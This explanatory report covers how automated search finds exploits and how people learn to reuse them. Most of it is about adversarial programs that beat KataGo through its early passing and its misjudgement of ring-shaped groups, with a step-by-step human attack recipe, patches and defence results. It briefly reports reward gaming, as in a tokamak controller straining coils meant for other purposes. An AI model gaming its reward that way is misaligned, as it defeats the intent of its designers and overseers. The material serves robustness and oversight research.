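# Turning machine-discovered exploits into strategies humans can understand and reuse

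## What a machine-discovered exploit is, and how a person can take it over

In 2022 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player of the board game Go, repeatedly beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human professional. Pelrine had learned how from the game records of a second program, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained only to make KataGo lose (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The second program won by capturing large rings of stones that KataGo wrongly rated as safe.

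An exploit is a repeatable way to make a system fail at its task while staying within what the system allows. Pelrine beat KataGo using only legal moves, whereas unplugging its computer would not count as an exploit. The victim is the system made to fail, here KataGo. Automated search is any machine process that tries many inputs or strategies and keeps those that work. It includes training by reward, in which a program acts, receives a score and gradually shifts towards whatever scored well. An adversary is a program trained this way solely to beat one particular victim, and it may be poor at the task in general. Transfer means that an exploit works against a system other than the one on which the search found it. For example, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pelrine used the same method to beat Leela Zero, another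 strong Go program.

### Why search finds what people miss

Much of a machine's advantage comes from the number of attempts it can make. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) gave people a puzzle in which a player makes ten moves through a network, and each link adds or subtracts points. The best route includes three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each. A player who always takes the best immediate reward never reaches those links and earns at most 2,000 of a possible 2,650 points. In five minutes of practice, people got through six puzzles and a learning program got through 1,000. Only one of the 600 people in groups without a machine found the best strategy. The program also settled on the greedy strategy at first, but it had enough attempts left to move past it. The researchers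 designed the puzzle around people's known tendency to avoid losses, so the one-in-600 result doesn't show how often search beats people elsewhere.

Trying many options helps more because the search includes moves that people skip. Engineers and expert players discard most options without noticing, usually for good reasons. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Researchers rewarded the controller for keeping the plasma stable, and it succeeded by using coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose. No engineer would have tried this, because it strains the machine. The physicists asked the team never to do it again, and the team took away the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, described such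 training as exploiting everything "without the notion of whether it's a bug or whether it's intended".

Because of this indifference, search can also exploit faults that nobody knows about. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution (2018)* describes simulated creatures that evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. They benefited from errors in the simulated physics that accumulated during fast motion. The researchers often learned of such bugs only from the odd behaviour that resulted.

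A search rewarded only for success tends to stop at the first thing that works well. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for ways to beat the computer-controlled goalie in an ice hockey video game. Twenty separate runs all ended in one of two shots. The team then withheld the reward for any shot of the same type within two metres of one that an earlier round had found, and the search moved on to others. Six of its finds matched exploits that human testers had discovered in hours-long sessions. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer, so the advantage over the testers was saving labour more than finding cleverer exploits.

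### Why a good average is no protection

A very strong system can still have exploits. Wang and colleagues note that a program that learns by playing against itself will tend to have met and corrected the weaknesses that are easy to find. The remaining failures occur in situations that rarely arise in ordinary use, so they barely affect the system's average performance there.

Random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the probability that it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay on its feet, and which fell about once in 110,000 runs. Someone who watches 10,000 runs has a 91 per cent chance of seeing no fall. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs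 about 3/*p* runs without a failure. Here that is about 330,000 runs, more than the 300,000 used to train the humanoid. A targeted search found a fall in about 33 runs. It used records from earlier versions of the humanoid, which fell more often, to predict which starting postures were dangerous, and tried those first. As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, this method depends on the earlier versions and the finished one failing in related ways.

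Whether one failure in 110,000 matters depends on how the inputs are chosen. If they arrive at random, the rate may be tolerable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)* borrows most of its approach to rare disasters from nuclear regulation and similar fields, but adds an adversarial element that those fields largely do not face. An opponent who knows an exploit creates the rare situation on purpose every time, so the average failure rate does not predict how often the system will fail against that opponent.

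A large number of requests can do similar damage without an opponent. A language model may answer safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that the riskiest questions in a small test can predict such failures across up to a thousand times as many requests. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that these forecasts are too low when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. An exploit that no tester has thought of is likely to be such an input.

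### From the machine's find to human use

An exploit recorded in a search program's log is of little use at first. Turning it into something people can use takes six steps: noticing that something works, isolating what matters, explaining why it works, stating when it applies, carrying it out unaided, and testing it on other systems.

Suppose a car park's payment machine charges 2 euros an hour. To check whether the machine can go wrong, the owner uses a search program to run a simulated copy of it through millions of visits with random vehicles, tickets and times. The program keeps every visit of an hour or more that costs the driver nothing. In one of these, a red van enters on Tuesday at 22:00, the driver loses the ticket and prints another, and the van leaves on Wednesday at 06:00.

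A tester reading the log notices that eight hours should have cost 16 euros. The tester runs the visit again, gets zero again, and checks that the owner had not declared a free day. Then comes the isolating, which means changing one detail at a time. A blue car pays nothing either. Keeping the original ticket makes no difference, and neither does parking on a Friday. But a van that enters at 01:00 and leaves at 06:00 pays 10 euros. What survives the trimming is a minimal example, the shortest case that still triggers the failure, without anything irrelevant: any vehicle, in at 23:00, out at midnight, no charge. (Programmers have had an automatic method for this kind of trimming, delta debugging, since Andreas Zeller introduced it in 1999.)

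The exploit works because the machine subtracts the clock time of entry from the clock time of exit and ignores the date. Six minus 22 is minus 16, and the machine turns negative charges into zero. Parking is therefore free whenever the clock time of exit is the same as that of entry, or earlier. It isn't free simply because it is night, since the machine charges 10 euros for the small hours. The tester can also use this explanation to predict a case that isn't in the log, because the search kept only free visits. A car that enters at 10:00 and leaves at 11:00 the next day pays 2 euros for 25 hours, instead of 50 euros.

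The tester now drives into the real car park at 19:00, leaves at 07:00 and pays nothing. This is human reproduction, in which a person carries out the exploit without machine help during the attempt. This exploit is easy to reproduce, but others need reactions faster than any human's, or a sequence too long to remember. Fuchs and colleagues gave their search only the buttons and sticks of an ordinary game controller, let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements, so that people could repeat whatever it found. In pilot experiments by Brinkmann and colleagues, strategies that required long and precise sequences proved too complex for participants to learn and pass on.

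Finally, the tester tries two other car parks. One has a machine from the same manufacturer and charges nothing overnight. The other has a machine that records dates, and it charges the full amount. The exploit transfers only to the first, as the tester's explanation predicts.

### Copying, understanding and producing new instances

People can skip some of these steps and still benefit. A driver who hears about the red van and parks from 22:00 to 06:00 every Tuesday has copied a found input. Success on that same input is evidence only of copying. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that such imitation keeps working as long as the situation stays the same. Adapting a technique to new conditions will often require knowing why it worked.

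Understanding the weakness is a separate achievement, and feeling that you understand it is poor evidence that you do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's argument that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often wrongly believe they know how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward. Several philosophers look instead at what a person can do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how a change in one part will affect the others. Similarly, a correct prediction about an altered case is evidence that a person understands an exploit, especially if the exploit should fail in that case. For example, a driver who understands the subtraction will say that a stay from 01:00 to 06:00 costs 10 euros,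 while one who believes nights are free will say it costs nothing.

Predicting a machine's error can be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, though. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people pictures that computer vision systems mislabel, some of which looked like nonsense. In eight experiments, the subjects correctly anticipated the machine's label over relevant alternatives. But a person can pick the machine's label without being able to say what in the picture produced it, or what change would remove the error.

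Producing new instances means finding working cases that nobody has shown you. The evidence is that a person succeeds on cases they chose themselves, without access to the search program. People who can do this often understand the exploit, but not always. A driver who follows the rule of thumb "stay past midnight" can get free nights all year without being able to explain why they are free. A person may also understand an exploit well enough to explain it perfectly but be too slow to carry it out.

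Brinkmann and colleagues measured the three almost separately. Each learner watched a recorded solution, repeated it, and later solved new networks alone. Learners also described their approach in writing. In the groups that had started with machine players, learners applied the best strategy to new networks, and in nine of the 15 groups it lasted through every later generation, after the machines were gone. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in each of those generations wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. These statements are the experiment's closest measure of understanding, but they are imperfect. A person can write "take the losses first" without knowing what in the network makes that work, and someone who does know may not write it down.

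Researchers who study how techniques spread disagree about how much understanding matters. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites experiments in which techniques improved from one generation to the next without accurate causal understanding, because people selectively copied whatever had worked. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a second study that used the same set-up as one of these experiments and found that understanding did help. Understanding probably matters more for exploits than for techniques in general, because the owner of a victim tends to patch it. If the car park's owner adds a charge of 20 euros whenever the subtraction gives a negative number, the Tuesday driver's method stops working. A driver who understands the fault can work out that 25 hours still cost 2 euros,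 since 11 minus 10 is positive.

This matters to overseers, the people responsible for judging whether an AI system's work or behaviour is acceptable. An overseer may receive a list of inputs on which a system fails and have to decide whether a patch has removed the weakness or only fixed the listed cases. Or the overseer may receive a strategy new to people and have to decide whether it is safe to adopt. Being told what the machine found may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat held that this normally does not happen. Stephen Grimm replies that a friend who explains a late arrival with the word "traffic" seems to pass on understanding quite directly. Can an overseer understand a weakness from a machine's find, or even find another instance of it, and how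 much of that does the job require?

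## Go: how a trained opponent found a way to beat KataGo

KataGo lost to its adversary because it misjudged which stones were safe from capture, so the attack is hard to follow without a few rules of Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. A single stone in the open has four liberties, and a large group may have dozens but can still be captured if the opponent fills them all.

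A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, however well they play. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can place only one stone at a time, and a stone in either eye would have no liberties. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while it remains on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Wang and colleagues used scoring that gives players a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Programs need a rule that a computer can apply, so Wang and colleagues chose a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard for computer Go. This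 version removes dead stones only from territory whose surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed for the rest of the game.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is built around a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives each possible next move a probability of being the one to play. The value is an estimate of the chance of winning.

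KataGo then refines these first guesses with a tree search. It follows one line of possible moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and updates its estimates for the earlier positions on the line. Then it starts again from the current position. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of visits, a measure of how hard it thinks. At each of its own turns along a line, the search picks the move with the highest

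average value + α × policy × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*)

where *N* is the number of positions examined so far from this point onwards, *n* is the number of those that begin with the move in question, and α is a constant. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the policy favours it and the search has hardly looked at it. On the opponent's turns the signs flip, so the search assumes replies that are bad for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo tends to play the move it has examined most.

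KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training shifts the policy towards the moves that the search favoured and the value towards the actual results. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better moves to learn from. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked was the strongest with a reliable rating at the time, and training it took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a data-centre GPU. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses the best human at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, its rating is over 600 points above the top player's, enough to win about 97 per cent of games.

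### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method so that the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games, instead of playing itself. The adversary trained only on its own turns so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, and started with random weights. Starting from a copy of KataGo's network might have just produced a stronger Go player. The method requires running KataGo on any chosen position, which anyone with a copy can do, but it doesn't require reading KataGo's weights.

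They also had to change the search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent plays as well as the program does, so it rates a plan that works only if KataGo blunders as worthless. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search therefore took its replies from KataGo's network. The faster version takes these replies straight from the policy, as if KataGo never searched. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search at every such turn, but this multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues trained with the faster version, even against victims that did search.

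A network that starts from random numbers loses practically every game against KataGo, which gives it little to learn from. One remedy was already part of KataGo's method. The network also learns to predict other outcomes, such as which player will end up owning each point, so it can learn even from a lost game. The other remedy was a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. The adversary began against a weak early version of KataGo, one of the old versions the project publishes, and moved on to a stronger version once it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, the curriculum continued after the adversary had reached the strongest version, raising KataGo's visits in steps from 2 to 131,072 and requiring a 75 per cent win rate at each step.

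### The pass attack

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secures one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary wins because its corner contains no KataGo stones and so counts as its territory, while the empty points in KataGo's much larger area border stones of both colours and count for neither player.

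In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent every time and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but one move later it lost by an average of 86 points.

A little search prevents this. At 8 visits, KataGo still lost 88 per cent of games to an adversary using the more accurate search, but it lost only 8 per cent at 16 visits, and the attack failed at 32 or more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the team's first account, had reported that the adversary won more than half its games against KataGo at near-superhuman settings. The lower figures come from later tests, with KataGo's settings closer to those used in real matches.

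Many Go players thought the attack was a technicality. In the LessWrong thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo wins these games under the rules people use, because human players would remove the dead stones before counting. On this view, KataGo was doing what its users want. A member of the research team replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, including the computer rules used in these games, and that its network receives the current rules as part of its input. KataGo also has an option to pass early as a courtesy to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched it off. Another participant accepted most of this but doubted that KataGo had learned much about such endings in training, since they may hardly ever have come up.

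The reply is right that KataGo failed at the task it had trained for. Wu estimates that between a few per cent and 20 per cent of its training data came from games under these rules or near equivalents. But the fault matters little to people who use KataGo, because it disappears at 32 visits and does not affect games under human rules.

Wang and colleagues then added a defence to KataGo's code that lets it pass only when every legal move it has left lies inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which confirms that it had been winning because KataGo passed early. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. But it also created a new vulnerability. In a standoff called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. The patched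 KataGo often has to move anyway. Another adversary, which started training from an early KataGo network, consistently set up such standoffs and beat the patched program, though it lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

With the early pass blocked, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary from random weights, and it learned a quite different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, surrounds the ring, and captures it. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, fewer than 2 per cent of KataGo's total, but many were against a KataGo that searched heavily, which takes a lot of compute. An earlier stage of the same adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's compute, already won 94 per cent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

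The finished adversary also beats unpatched KataGo, so it does not depend on odd behaviour that the patch introduced. The adversary used 600 visits per move in the games below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough. A result of 72 per cent over 50 games is compatible with a true rate of about 58 to 84 per cent. To finish those games in reasonable time, the team also ran KataGo's search in 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so few users could avoid the problem by increasing the search.

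More search helps KataGo. Pelrine chose ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made the mistake that lost the game. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. The team tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, and even with a billion visits KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary learned the ring attack in stages. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by luring it into forming a large group with few liberties, among many single stones that KataGo could have captured. The group was usually not a ring, and the trick almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the main method at around 270 million steps. The adversary did not begin to win consistently against KataGo with search until close to 500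 million steps, apparently because the fatal mistake now came further ahead of the capture, which made it harder to detect by search. In a sample of the adversary's wins against ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary playing against weaker search.

This attack does not depend on how the game is scored. KataGo loses the ring by ordinary capture, and so loses the game under both human and computer rules. The patched version, which cannot pass early, lost 95.7 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits.

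The attack also works against other Go programs, though only weakly when the adversary carries it out. Without any training against them, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than any human. Its search assumed that these opponents would reply as KataGo would, so it constantly mispredicted their moves. The low win rates probably reflect this limitation more than any resistance to the attack. In the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu describes running Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on positions with rings. All of them misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo does. People have since beaten several such programs by carrying out the attack themselves.

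In a separate project, *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) used a similar method to train opponents against copies of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo adapts. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent trained for Go won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. The strength of the version of AlphaZero it beat is uncertain, because nobody has tested that version against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from around the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman.

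### Beating KataGo, losing to a novice

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. A novice on the team played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up with a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Wang and colleagues treat this as the test of whether they have found an exploit. If they had trained a better Go player with 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, it would also have beaten KataGo, but its wins would have revealed no particular weakness.

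The result is also surprising in theory, because KataGo is very strong and still loses to an opponent that a beginner can beat. An idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Self-play in practice has no such guarantee, but Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C.

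The comparison has a gap because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played against people, so it had a poor model of its opponent. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better model would not have helped much, since their adversaries often do badly even against other versions of KataGo. For example, the non-ring attack from the middle of training got worse against a weak early version of KataGo while it was getting better against the strongest. Like many human beginners, the early version makes a lot of unnecessary defensive moves, and some of these happened to save the group under attack.

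### One game

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which the patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits. White, the adversary, plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. A strong human playing Black would be just as far ahead.

At move 20 White begins to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By any normal judgement these stones are dead. White plays its other moves near the edges, leaving the centre to KataGo. Pelrine, who analysed the game, suspects this helps White later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it ignores White's moves there.

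From move 74, White puts the "dead" stones to use. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which have formed a loop with no connection to the rest of KataGo's position. KataGo can still save the loop and win by a huge margin until White plays move 189. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The game goes on for 109 moves after move 189, and White wins by 83.5 points.

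In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapses very late, often one move before the capture, sometimes after swinging wildly. In a second game on the same page, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, the estimate swung repeatedly during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. It fell from 91 per cent at move 248 to below 1 per cent at move 250, was back above 99 per cent at move 254, and was below 1 per cent again at move 266. It then rose to 99 per cent at move 268 and fell below 1 per cent at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's own estimates changed far more slowly.

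### What goes wrong inside the network

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from a point and its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass running totals from stone to stone, layer by layer. This works for a chain with ends, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again. The network might then count ten liberties for a ring that has five, and rate the ring as far safer than it is.

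The correct method, which keeps track of what it has already counted, is harder to learn. Wu guesses that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play gave the network little reason to learn that method. Wu has no direct proof of this explanation, and put the probability that it is broadly right at over 70 per cent. The best support for it is that the misjudgement goes away when someone edits the position to break the ring but leaves the rest of the fight unchanged.

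A later experiment counts against part of this account. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network that does not rely on passing information between neighbours. The program also lost to cyclic attacks. They therefore suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its errors. Their result fits well with the other part of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare in self-play.

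Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a given position. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The best move and the fate of every group were the same in both, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Each layer has 256 channels, grids with one number for each point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken, and nothing comparable happened in earlier layers. The channels did not react this way when the team moved a stone in a position whose ring already had a gap. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on positions with rings.

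So the network contains a signal that depends on whether a ring is complete, and training on rings changes that signal. The study does not establish what the channels compute or whether they cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels directly as a next step. They also warn that layer 26 may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer, because the original and retrained networks already differ markedly by about layer 21.

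## Go: how people learned the attack, and what patching changed

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team that trained the cyclic adversary, learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records. Pelrine then played strong programs without computer help during the games. According to *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Pelrine had reached amateur 6 dan, below professional level but roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. Pelrine also analysed dozens of the adversary's wins for the team. Wang and colleagues do not report how long the learning took or how many early attempts failed.

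### The attack in steps

The following steps combine Wang and colleagues' account of Pelrine's games with a recipe that *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* gives for other players.

1. Place a small group of stones in an area that the program controls. The recipe recommends giving the group just enough room to live, but stones that look dead can also serve.
2. Let the program surround the group. When the surrounding stones link up, they form the ring.
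3. Surround the ring loosely from outside. The outer stones don't need two eyes, as long as they stop the ring from connecting to the program's other groups.
4. Fill the ring's liberties. An ordinary count may suggest that the program will win the race to capture, but the recipe's advice is to go ahead anyway, because the program usually plays small, slack moves elsewhere. Answer only the threats that demand a reply.
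5. Throughout, keep enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring wins the game.

In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36, had arranged the stones by move 95 so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move, and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. Against Leela Zero, Pelrine completed the inner group at move 61 and the encirclement at move 156, and the program resigned at move 199.

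The plan is simple but takes skill to carry out. In one game, Pelrine gave the program nine extra stones at the start, and at move 141 the encirclement still had so many gaps that the program could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones.

A player doesn't need to know what goes wrong inside the network, though. Wu's explanation is that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once. The recipe's author doubted that this fully explained the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. The recipe works whichever of them is right, because it depends only on which shape to build and on the program's failure to defend it.

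### Pelrine's results

Pelrine played the longest series against JBXKata005, a modified KataGo that had no connection to the research team and was the strongest program available on the KGS server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games and lost the other at the fifth step. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, adds that Pelrine captured the ring in that game too, but the program had enough points left to win.

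Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine extra stones. A top human player given nine extra stones would win practically every game against any opponent. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games. The team also published one win against Leela Zero and one against KataGo, both playing at 100,000 visits. That KataGo used a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament. The new network should be at least as strong as the one the adversary had learned to beat.

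With so few games, the true win rates could be well away from the observed ones. An exact binomial interval gives the range that is compatible with a result. Its lower end is the win rate at which a player would do this well or better only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a player would do this badly or worse only 2.5 per cent of the time. For 14 wins in 15 games, the lower end is the solution of

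15*p*¹⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁵ = 0.025

which is about 0.68. The table gives the intervals for Pelrine's two series and for the adversary's games against programs it had not trained on.

| Attacker | Opponent | Opponent's search per move | Games won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelrine | JBXKata005 | KGS settings | 14 of 15 | 68–99.8% |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 | 30–93% |
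| Adversary | Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 3–12% |
| Adversary | ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 1–8% |

The calculation assumes that the chance of winning is the same in every game, which is doubtful for a player still learning. The single wins at 100,000 visits show that a person can make the attack work at that level, but not how often.

### Why a person did better than the adversary

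Pelrine won 67 per cent of nine games against Leela Zero, and the adversary won 6 per cent of its games. Leela Zero could examine about ten times as many positions per move against the adversary, and more search weakens the attack. A later adversary, for example, beat a patched KataGo in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and in 27 per cent at 65,536. The difference between Pelrine and the adversary is larger than that, and the intervals for their win rates don't overlap, so search is probably not the whole explanation, though nine games are too few to be sure. Other people have beaten ELF OpenGo with the attack, but Wang and colleagues give no win rate for them, so they can't be compared with the adversary.

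The difference between the adversary and Pelrine is not literally that one memorised particular sequences of moves and the other learned the general idea. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo reply differently from KataGo, so a memorised sequence would soon have failed against them. Yet a member of the research team reports in the forum discussion that the adversary's wins against them came from capturing rings. The adversary also won 2.5 per cent of its games against a program with a quite different type of network, again without having trained against it.

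A better explanation is that the adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies, whereas Pelrine could respond to what Leela Zero actually did. Bad predictions also made the adversary lose games against KataGo itself. It lost nine of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and Pelrine found that in five of them it had made a mistake in a winning position. In those games its search had modeled KataGo as replying without searching. When the team let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five positions, in two of them with only ten simulated visits.

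The direct test would be to give the adversary accurate predictions of Leela Zero's moves and replay the match. The team didn't do this because it would have taken a lot of programming, and the same team member was unsure it would help.

### Other players

Pelrine is only one expert, and an author of the study, so independent reproductions matter. Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from Tencent. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, lists the Chinese program Golaxy as also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. A player on the video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone handicap.

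These reports show that people outside the team can carry out the attack, but not how easily, because they describe wins without counting failures. The recipe's author warns readers that they "personally probably can't" beat the program, and recommends the method only to players who already have good basic skills.

Some players found arrangements of rings that were not among the positions Wu first used to patch KataGo, and Wu added some of these to its training. Finding them is better evidence of understanding than another win with a familiar ring, because the players had to work out for themselves which other positions would fool the program.

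Forum users also argued about who deserved the credit. One commenter thought it misleading to say that humans beat KataGo, when a training run had found the strategy using up to 14 per cent of KataGo's own compute. The recipe's author compared this to a chess player using a computer to prepare for a match. Both have a point. Go players had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before the training run found it. People could then use the strategy without a computer's help.

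### The first patch

A strong human who lost a huge ring to Pelrine would probably be more careful in the next game. KataGo's network stays the same between games unless it is trained further, so Pelrine could keep using the same plan.

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. Wu picked the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Wu added positions that other players had found.

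The original adversary's win rate fell steadily over the next six months. Against KataGo's May 2023 network, it won 5.9 per cent of 2,000 games when KataGo did not search, and none of 400 games when KataGo searched with 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against patched networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute of the original training. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent over 400 games at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won seven of 40 games (exact confidence interval 7 to 33 per cent).

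The adversary still won by capturing a ring, though in the game the team published, the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the rings in its training examples and similar ones, but not to judge rings in general. The adversary had also become more specialised, and its win rate against the original KataGo dropped from 97 to 56 per cent.

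The patch did increase the compute needed to train the attack. The team estimates, by rough extrapolation, that reaching a 90 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days of further training, more than four times the compute used to train the original adversary.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more determined effort could remove the weakness. A program fails their test if a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its moves and, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately do much better. They didn't require a program to be unbeatable, since a stronger program could always beat it fairly.

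The first defence was Wu's own further training of KataGo. The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much training on rings as the May 2023 network, but the team trained a new cyclic adversary that beat it. Wu then added positions from the new attack to KataGo's training, and the team attacked the May 2024 network. This took another 293 GPU-days and produced an adversary that won by building larger, oblong rings.

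For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With a little search, each version of KataGo beat the adversary it had trained against, and usually all the earlier ones too. But at 4,096 visits, the ninth version still lost most of its games to the next adversary trained against it.

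The third defence was the program with a vision transformer. It plays about as well as the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary needed only 409 more GPU-days of training to beat it most of the time.

The table shows how often a cyclic adversary trained against each program beat it. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

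| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
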